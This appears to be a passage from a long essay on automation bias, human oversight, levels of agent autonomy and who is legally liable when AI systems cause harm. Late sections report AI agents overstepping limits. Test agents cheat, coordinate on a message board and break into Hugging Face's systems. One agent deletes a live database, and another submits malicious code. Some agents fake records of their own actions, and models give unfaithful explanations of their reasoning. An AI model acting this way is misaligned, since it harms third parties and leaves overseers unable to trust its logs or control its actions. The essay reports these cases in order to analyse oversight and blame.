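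Much of what Bainbridge describes applies to AI. A lawyer who approves drafts all day writes fewer of them, and may gradually become worse at judging them. The comparison is weaker for a single chatbot answer, because a student can spend an afternoon checking one paragraph, while a plant operator may have only seconds. The problems Bainbridge describes are most likely when people approve a long series of mostly correct outputs or watch an agent work.

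### What doctors do with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in an AI's advice and counting how many people notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a usable product would be, so these figures don't predict how many errors radiologists miss at work.

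Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what AI models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

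Doctors who got the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for those who got the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. Yet the doctors could ignore the advice, and only about 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

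Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, compared doctors' answers before and after they saw an AI's. They gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether those sources supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Doctors corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

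In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these cases. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it.

These groups are small, and a doctor who already found the AI convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Reading the sources was still a useful check. On questions where most of the doctors found a supporting source, the AI was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent where they didn't. But the check fails when a wrong answer comes with a convincing source. A lawyer can find out in five minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, but these doctors were looking at real sources and had to decide whether they answered the question.

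### Office work and programming

People outside medicine also let errors through, and the design of the task affects how many. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to extract carbon dioxide figures from company reports, with suggested values that they believed came from an AI. Participants who had to supply the right value whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

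The extra work in this experiment was small, and many workplaces ask for more. The Federation of State Medical Boards, for example, expects doctors to record why they depart from AI advice. There are good reasons for such records, but busy doctors will probably agree with the AI more often if they can do so with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort.

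Programmers can check an AI's work by running the code, a check that most office workers lack. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in a first programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in ordinary language and an AI wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing a subtle bug. Across 2,636 sessions, students were more likely to edit the code themselves, and to succeed on the next attempt, after a planted bug than after their own prompt had produced faulty code.

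The instructors had warned students that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and failed tests showed them that something was wrong. The results therefore show how beginners fix an error once they know about it, but not how many bugs they would have noticed without the tests. Every student was warned, so we can't tell how much difference the warning made.

### Where people catch most of the errors

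Pathologists did much better than the radiologists who read the mammograms. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI system. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those, or a tenth, a pathologist was less accurate because they adopted its error. Pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong for other reasons.

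*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias in about 7 percent of cases in another pathology experiment. Time pressure didn't appear to make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. But pathologists in a hurry moved closer to the AI's wrong answers, so their errors could be more serious.

Evidence from ordinary clinics is also fairly reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers couldn't reliably distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without it, so there was no sign that doctors were just adopting its assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, so the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

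No single study explains why some groups catch more errors than others. People probably catch more when they can quickly consult independent evidence that is hard to misread, such as a failed test or a source that plainly doesn't support the answer. How the errors arise probably matters too. Dratsch's team chose the errors after deliberately building up trust, while the lung system made its own mistakes, some of which may have been obvious to a pathologist.

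Even people who check well will miss some errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 230 of 10,000 readings, about the rate in the lung trial, and pathologists catch nine in ten of its errors. Twenty-three patients would still get a wrong result. A hospital can't infer carelessness from one of those results alone. It would have to look at how the pathologist worked, or compare the pathologist's miss rate with that of colleagues who have the same tool and workload.

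### When the AI explains itself

If users can't tell whether an answer is right, the AI could explain how it got there. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations keep people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. An AI can make an answer about a contract easier to check by pointing to the clause it depends on, whereas three fluent paragraphs of explanation may only make the answer more persuasive.

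In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors tried to diagnose a case of a rare blood disorder alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the AI's answer was misleading, their second attempts were often no better than their first, and sometimes worse. Seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The researchers could estimate the size of the effect only very roughly.

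An AI's mistakes are hard to catch partly because the user may be unable to see why it produced a given output. A language model calculates each word using billions of numbers set during training, and none of them can be read as a rule such as "raise the risk score for larger spots", so the developer can't simply look up the reason either.

The AI may also give a reason that isn't the real one. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum and separately worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. In another experiment, they slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

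An explanation can help a user check an AI's answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI got it. If an AI says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, anyone who knows that method can confirm that the answer is 95, even if the model worked it out differently. The danger is greater when the user can't confirm the answer that way and the explanation leaves out what determined it. If a system for screening job applicants marks someone down because of their postcode but cites a lack of experience, a manager who checks the stated reason may find nothing wrong with it.

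### If specialists struggle, what can a lay user do?

Professional testers also find AI systems increasingly hard to oversee. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. One way to oversee an agent is to have another AI model review its actions and its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the institute's underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

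OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, partly because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

These researchers mainly want to catch agents that misbehave, which is harder than checking a train time. A lay user can compare a model's answer with the railway's website, or refuse an agent access to their bank account, without understanding how the AI works. But if users have no independent source and no way to limit what the system does, telling them to "verify" means expecting them to do something that specialists find difficult even with tools and time that users lack. They can then choose only whether to rely on the system at all, and employees and patients often don't have that choice.

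Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI shouldn't become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Users can do little about this, because developers decide how to build and train their models.

### Does human oversight protect people or the system?

Governments often respond to such problems by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Because the policies assume that people can, he argued, they give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the official who reviews it, which makes it easier for the agency and the vendor to avoid answering for any harm the algorithm causes.

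Green wants institutions to carry more of the burden. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify that choice, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is probably too general, since the dermatologists and pathologists caught many errors. But requiring evidence makes sense even if some staff can catch errors, because their agency could then show it. Without such evidence, an agency would have no reason to treat a signature as a safeguard.

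*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving complex, automated systems and describes how the person closest to such a system can take the blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, and it can arise by accident or by design.

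The best-known possible example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

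Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

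Vasquez meets the conditions for blame better than most people in a moral crumple zone. She could brake, she knew that watching the road was her job, and nobody made her use her phone. But Uber had asked her to stay alert, alone, in a car that nearly always drove itself, a task Bainbridge had warned that people do badly. Both were at fault, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges, which is why the case fits Elish's pattern.

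### Do people feel less responsible?

Relying on AI may also weaken the sense of responsibility that makes people check. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes studies of what influences drivers to retake control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible in such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to intervene. Intentions can differ from what people do at the wheel, so this is fairly indirect evidence about real driving.

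Other research has mixed results. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, only people with no choice of remedy felt less responsible for a crash. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 heart doctors and 20 patients about a planned system for ruling out heart disease. Some interviewees expected it to shift responsibility and trust in the clinic, but none had used it yet, so the study doesn't show whether it would.

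If AI does make people feel less responsible, that favours the user-responsibility rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Users who know they will have to explain a decision may look harder at the advice behind it. But the threat of punishment can't give them information that the system doesn't provide.

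### Would better training solve the problem?

Supporters of the rule can accept all this and still argue that people who check badly need better training. Schools teach pupils to read critically, and doctors learn to question a laboratory result that doesn't fit the patient. Some evidence supports this argument. When the AI was wrong about a mammogram, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The Auckland course also gave students repeated practice in reading and repairing AI code, which most people who use AI at work have never had.

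But experience took years to acquire, and even the best radiologists were still wrong about more than half of those mammograms. The doctors in Pakistan lost a lot of accuracy despite 20 hours of training. They had all taken the training, so it may have prevented a larger loss, but most employers will probably provide less. Training also can't help a radiologist check a single risk score when there is no independent evidence to check it against. And people lose skills they seldom use, so a course before the system is introduced won't be enough.

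Training therefore has to continue, and employers need to find out whether it works. Airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage, which keeps staff alert and records how many they miss. A hospital or law firm could similarly plant known errors in AI output and remove them before anyone acts on them. If most trained staff catch 95 of 100 planted errors and one person catches 60, the employer has a reason to ask that person why. If everyone catches about 60, the employer should change the tool, the deadlines or the checking procedure before disciplining anyone for missing the rest.

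## At what level of autonomy does the user lose control?

Planting errors in an AI's work can test how well people check it, but only if someone reviews the work before it takes effect. An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. It defines autonomy as how far the developer designed an agent to work without the user's involvement. This is separate from ability, because a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action.

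In one thought experiment, a user asks the same agent for the same research report, on the use of generative AI in the United States, at every level of autonomy.

| User's role | What the user decides | What the user sees | What the user can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The plan and every judgement along the way | Everything, since the agent acts only on request | Any action, by not asking for it |
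| Collaborator | The plan, together with the agent, and who does which part | The agent's progress, in a shared document | Any part of the agent's work, by taking it over |
| Consultant | Preferences and general direction | The plan, the findings so far and the agent's questions | The agent, by pausing it and asking for changes |
| Approver | Which kinds of action need approval, then yes or no | The plan, for information only, and requests for approval | Actions that the agent submits for approval |
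| Observer | The original request | Activity logs | Everything at once, with an emergency off-switch |

A user acting as an operator usually meets all three conditions for blame (control, knowledge and fair opportunity). The user decides which studies to read and can check any of the agent's summaries against the original study. If a wrong figure ends up in the report, it is normally fair to hold the user alone responsible.

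A collaborator still has control and can see what the agent is doing through the shared document. Fair opportunity is less certain, because the agent reads studies while the user analyses data, and few people can follow someone else's work closely while doing their own. But a user who has time to read the agent's half before sending off the report has no excuse for skipping it.

The user starts to lose knowledge of the agent's work at the consultant level. The agent asks which topics to explore and checks its references with the user, but it also selects what to ask about. If it omits the largest survey on the subject without saying so, the user may not think to ask about it. The user can pause the agent and have it redo a step, but first has to notice that something is wrong. The strong form of the user-responsibility rule begins to fail here, since the developer's design partly determines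 what the user finds out.

An approver has even less information. In the example, the agent picks a dataset and analyses it without asking, then asks the user to confirm that the report will have bullet points. A user who agrees has approved the format but may know nothing about the choice of data. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe a similar division, in which the user sets the ends and the agent chooses the means. They argue that it becomes practically impossible to separate the person's contribution from the machine's. That seems too strong for an agent that keeps a log, because the log can show who chose the dataset, though not whether the user had a real chance to object.

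An observer can only let the agent run or switch it off. All three conditions may still hold for the decision to start it, so someone who runs a fully autonomous agent on a company's live accounts may well deserve blame. The conditions rarely hold for a single wrong step by the agent, which the user may first see in the log when it is too late to stop it.

### Is approval the turning point?

Approval is a plausible turning point, where the user keeps formal control but has less real control. When an approver clicks yes, the record looks like a decision even if the user had already approved two hundred similar requests that morning. An observer's log, by contrast, is unlikely to be mistaken for consent. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and about agents that fail to recognise which actions are important enough to need approval.

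Long tasks are a problem even for a reviewer who never gets tired. In an invented example, an agent gets 0.5 percent of its steps wrong, and a reviewer who looks at every step catches 80 percent of the errors, so 0.1 percent of steps go wrong unnoticed. The chance of at least one unnoticed error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent, in a task of 10 steps, and 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 percent, in a task of 400 steps. At half a minute a step, the reviewer needs 5 minutes for the short task and 200 minutes for the long one. To get the risk in the long task down to 1 percent, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.5 percent of the errors.

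This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong or overlooked step doesn't make another more likely. Real errors often cluster. An agent that misreads a currency early on may get fifty later steps wrong as a result. With the same average error rate, clustering means that more tasks finish without any error, but the tasks that do go wrong contain many more errors.

Users don't have to check every step. A programmer can let an agent make 400 changes and then test the finished program, which may reveal most of the errors in a few minutes. Testing afterward doesn't help with a step nobody can undo, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file.

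### How often do people let coding agents run?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). (An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93 percent.) A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how carefully people review, Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command per session. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If the reviewer in the illustration caught only 5 percent of errors, the chance of at least one unnoticed error in 400 steps would be 85 percent, compared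 with 87 percent without any review.

The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since the same article announced a replacement for manual approval. But the decline over a session fits the earlier research on how people check machines.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and gives the user some idea of where the work is going. The user learns very little from a request to run the sixtieth command of the day. Approval can therefore preserve real control if requests are few and each concerns something the user can judge.

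Users can also keep some control without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were watching and stepping in when needed. That is a reasonable reading, although users may have missed other problems, and some interruptions happened because Claude was slow.

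The claim about approval is therefore only partly right. Users lose real control when they get more approval requests than they can consider carefully, which can happen at more than one level of autonomy. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that asks before every command has less autonomy than one that asks three times in a task. But the user who gets three requests may have more control, if those requests cover the decisions that matter most.

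Anthropic's data suggest that users could practically review each irreversible action before an agent takes it. Only 0.8 percent of the actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface appeared to be irreversible, like emailing a customer. At that rate, a task of 400 steps would include about three, and a user could spend five minutes on each. But Claude itself classified the actions, and the average covers very different kinds of work. Someone also has to identify the irreversible steps in advance, because an agent that mistakes one for a routine step won't ask for approval.

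Anthropic now leaves most of that sorting to software. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. An automated check allows actions it classes as safe and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for another way or asks the user. The check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, though people may choose different modes for different kinds of work. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

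The programmer Willison (2026) agrees with Anthropic that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads.

If auto mode is safer, Anthropic was right to make it the default. But it also means that Anthropic's software, rather than the user, now evaluates most individual actions. Users can still turn auto mode off, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A programmer who ignores that advice and lets the agent work on a hospital's live database deserves blame if it deletes records. Someone who left the default on for an ordinary task deserves much less blame if something goes wrong.

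### Where British law draws the line for cars

Driving is the one common activity for which lawmakers have set the point at which a user stops being responsible for what the machine does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. At level 0 the car gives at most warnings and momentary help. At level 1 it helps with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver must still watch the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person must take over when it signals. A level 4 car also drives itself under certain conditions, but nobody has to take over while those conditions hold. A level 5 car can drive itself wherever a person could.

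Responsibility changes most between levels 2 and 3, because at level 3 the person no longer has to watch the road. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a similar threshold without using the level numbers. A car passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". The government must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

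The Act calls the person in the driving seat of such a car the "user-in-charge" while the authorised system is on. If the car runs a red light, the Act protects that person from prosecution, because the offence arises from the way the car drove. The user-in-charge keeps the other duties of a driver, so the protection doesn't cover being drunk or unlicensed, failing to pay a toll, or walking away from a badly parked car. Users also lose the protection if they tamper with the car so that the system works outside the places and conditions the government has authorised.

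The most important remaining duty is to take over when the car issues a "transition demand". A driver who ignores one until the time runs out generally loses the protection for what happens next. In return, the government must set requirements so that, as far as reasonably practicable:

- anyone who might legally be in charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- the driver has enough time to prepare and take control
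- the car keeps driving safely during that time, and copes safely if the driver doesn't respond.

These requirements come close to the three conditions for blame. A driver must know that the car needs help, have time to react and be able to take control. The requirements also rule out a duty to take over instantly, which Porter and colleagues criticise.

Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The company must be of good repute and financial standing. *Automated Vehicles Act*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes it as responsible for how the vehicle drives. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

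The immunity covers criminal offences and penalty charges, but not compensation for crash victims. Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which generally makes the insurer pay first. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that this Act is already in force.

No driver can rely on the new immunity yet. The law firm CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. The government can't authorise any car until its statement of safety principles takes effect, and a consultation on the draft closed only in September 2026. Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since May, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use one. Its cars run under private hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

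### A jury divides the blame

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a car below the British threshold, in which the driver was supposed to keep watching. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

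In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver, McGee, 67 percent responsible, according to CarComplaints.com's *Benavides v. Tesla*. The award against Tesla was $242.57 million. About $43 million of that was compensation, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026), and $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had admitted that he was wrong to be distracted and had settled separately, Fortune (2025) reports.

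The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features it lacked: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of the case, says that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car.

Business groups argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that only McGee was to blame. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. Drivers knew they had to stay alert, and the groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Braking for obstacles outside the lane might also have made cars stop for nonexistent hazards with other cars close behind.

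This is a strong case against McGee, who could have braked, knew he was supposed to watch the road and had no need to reach for his phone. It is weaker as a defence of Tesla. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, including when people use it in a "reasonably foreseeable manner". A company can foresee that people will look away from the road when the car does much of the steering. It is less clear whether Tesla should have installed those features in 2019, since, according to the brief, they were neither standard nor widely available at the time.

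In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report citing the news site Electrek.

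The British immunity wouldn't have protected McGee, because Autopilot required him to watch the road. Yet the jury held Tesla partly responsible. If the verdict stands, the strong form of the user-responsibility rule can fail even at a low level of autonomy, when a product makes a predictable lapse more likely or does too little to guard against it. A scale of autonomy levels helps us decide how much to expect of the user, but it doesn't settle what the developer should have done.

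### Why agents are harder to certify than cars

A car has one main job. Traffic law already defines much of what counts as bad driving, and a regulator can compare a self-driving car's record with that of careful human drivers. An authorisation must also specify where and in what circumstances the system can drive itself. An AI agent, by contrast, might answer customers in the morning and rewrite a payroll program in the afternoon. Correspondence has no equivalent of traffic law, and whether an email was a mistake may depend on what its sender wanted.

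It is also harder to tell who is in control of a coding agent than of a car. The British Act requires each authorisation to make it possible to tell which self-driving feature, if any, is on at a given moment. A Claude Code user can change modes mid-task with a keystroke. One session could include a plan the user read closely, 50 commands they approved without much thought and 300 that only the automated check reviewed. Assigning one level of autonomy to the whole session would hide these differences, which matter for blame.

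Handing over control is also less predictable with an agent than with a car. A car whose driver doesn't respond may be able to slow down and stop, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had carried on.

Feng and colleagues propose something similar to the British authorisation. An outside body would test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which it may work with particular tools in a particular setting. This could suit a narrow task such as matching invoices. The staged schemes for medical AI also benefit from narrow tasks, since a regulator can list what the system may do. But a change of tools or setting could invalidate the certificate, and people connect general-purpose agents to new programs all the time.

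Under the British approach, the person in the driving seat doesn't answer for how a car drives if it is safe enough that nobody has to watch it. That principle doesn't depend on certification. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly for making it more practical to leave its models running for hours, while its consumer terms make users responsible for all the actions Claude takes on their instructions. A developer that encourages people to stop approving each step should share responsibility for the steps its check wrongly lets through. The user would still answer for the task they chose, the access they gave the agent and any warning they ignored.

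## Who answers when an AI agent does what nobody asked?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of hidden data by exploiting one specified weakness in a target program, and the agents were told that other methods would not count. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution.

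OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access. Some that were stuck on tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found out how to leave messages for one another and get online. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then joined it anyway. A few declined. The attack didn't improve their scores. Most already had the hidden data, and the extra check they were trying to get past wasn't part of OpenAI's version of the test.

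When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but did not know whose agents were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. In August it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It also admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen some unauthorised internet access and an agent using a message board. Neither statement deals with legal liability. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent and decided not to sue for now. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

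OpenAI was both the user and the developer in this incident. It trained the models, switched off some of their safeguards and set the task, so it is responsible even under the strong form of the user-responsibility rule. It is much less obvious who is responsible when a customer sets the task.

### What if a small business had set the task?

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database. Cursor made the agent, which ran on a model from Anthropic.

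PocketOS damaged its own data. Suppose instead that a car parts shop with six employees asks an agent to collect competitors' prices from public web pages. The agent comes across a rival's password posted online, logs in to the rival's private system and copies its customer list. The shop is both deployer and user, but it didn't train the model and can't change it.

The shop would also struggle to find out what went wrong. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI, and METR warns that those analyses contained errors. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent records, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. All the fakes METR found were small experiments. But a log is the shop's best evidence of what it asked for and what the agent did, and a capable agent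 may be able to alter it.

The shop controls the agent mainly through instructions, and these don't give full control. In a July 2026 AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

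AISI's result alone doesn't show that models ignore prohibitions, because naming a model's target isn't the same as forbidding the attack. But ExploitGym's instructions did rule out other methods, and hundreds of agents tried them anyway.

Both tests ran without some of the safeguards that paying customers get, so neither shows how often an ordinary product would do this. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's usual standing instructions and surrounding software to the same kind of test, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The car-parts shop would therefore face a much smaller risk than OpenAI did in July. But most of that reduction comes from the developer's choices, which the shop may not know about.

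### Did the user intend it?

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who get into a computer intentionally and without authorisation. The software developer Laurie Voss goes through the possible charges in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026). Even the offences that cover careless damage require the access to be intentional, so negligent access is not an offence under the Act. The shop owner asked for public prices and never meant the agent to log in anywhere. A charge of helping the agent would also fail, because such charges require deliberate participation in the crime, according to Just Security.

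Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he describes this as building or prompting the system despite being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. Knowing that agents occasionally misbehave falls far short of that standard.

Intent is a good basis for holding the user responsible when the user wants the harm. An owner who tells the agent to get into the rival's system is like someone who orders a dog to attack. A prosecutor also has a much better case if the owner sees in the log that the agent has found a password and lets it carry on, because from then on the owner knows about the break-in and could stop it.

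Voss found only one earlier case in which a bot had clearly done something criminal. A Swiss art collective gave a bot $100 a week to buy random items from illegal online markets, and it bought ten ecstasy pills. The police kept the bot for three months, then dropped the case without charging anyone. The artists hadn't asked for drugs, but they could easily have foreseen that the bot would buy some.

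Some lawyers want to close this gap by attributing an agent's purposes to the people behind it. Voss describes a paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that legal intent has always been a way to assign responsibility, never a description of anyone's state of mind. On that view, courts could infer intent from the agent's conduct without treating the agent as a person. Voss likes the idea but thinks it would take new law. Courts could also end up convicting the shop owner of a crime they had tried to prevent, which is a serious objection when the penalty includes prison.

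### Could the user have foreseen it?

Negligence doesn't require intent, so the rival could win damages by showing that a careful shop would have foreseen this kind of harm and guarded against it.

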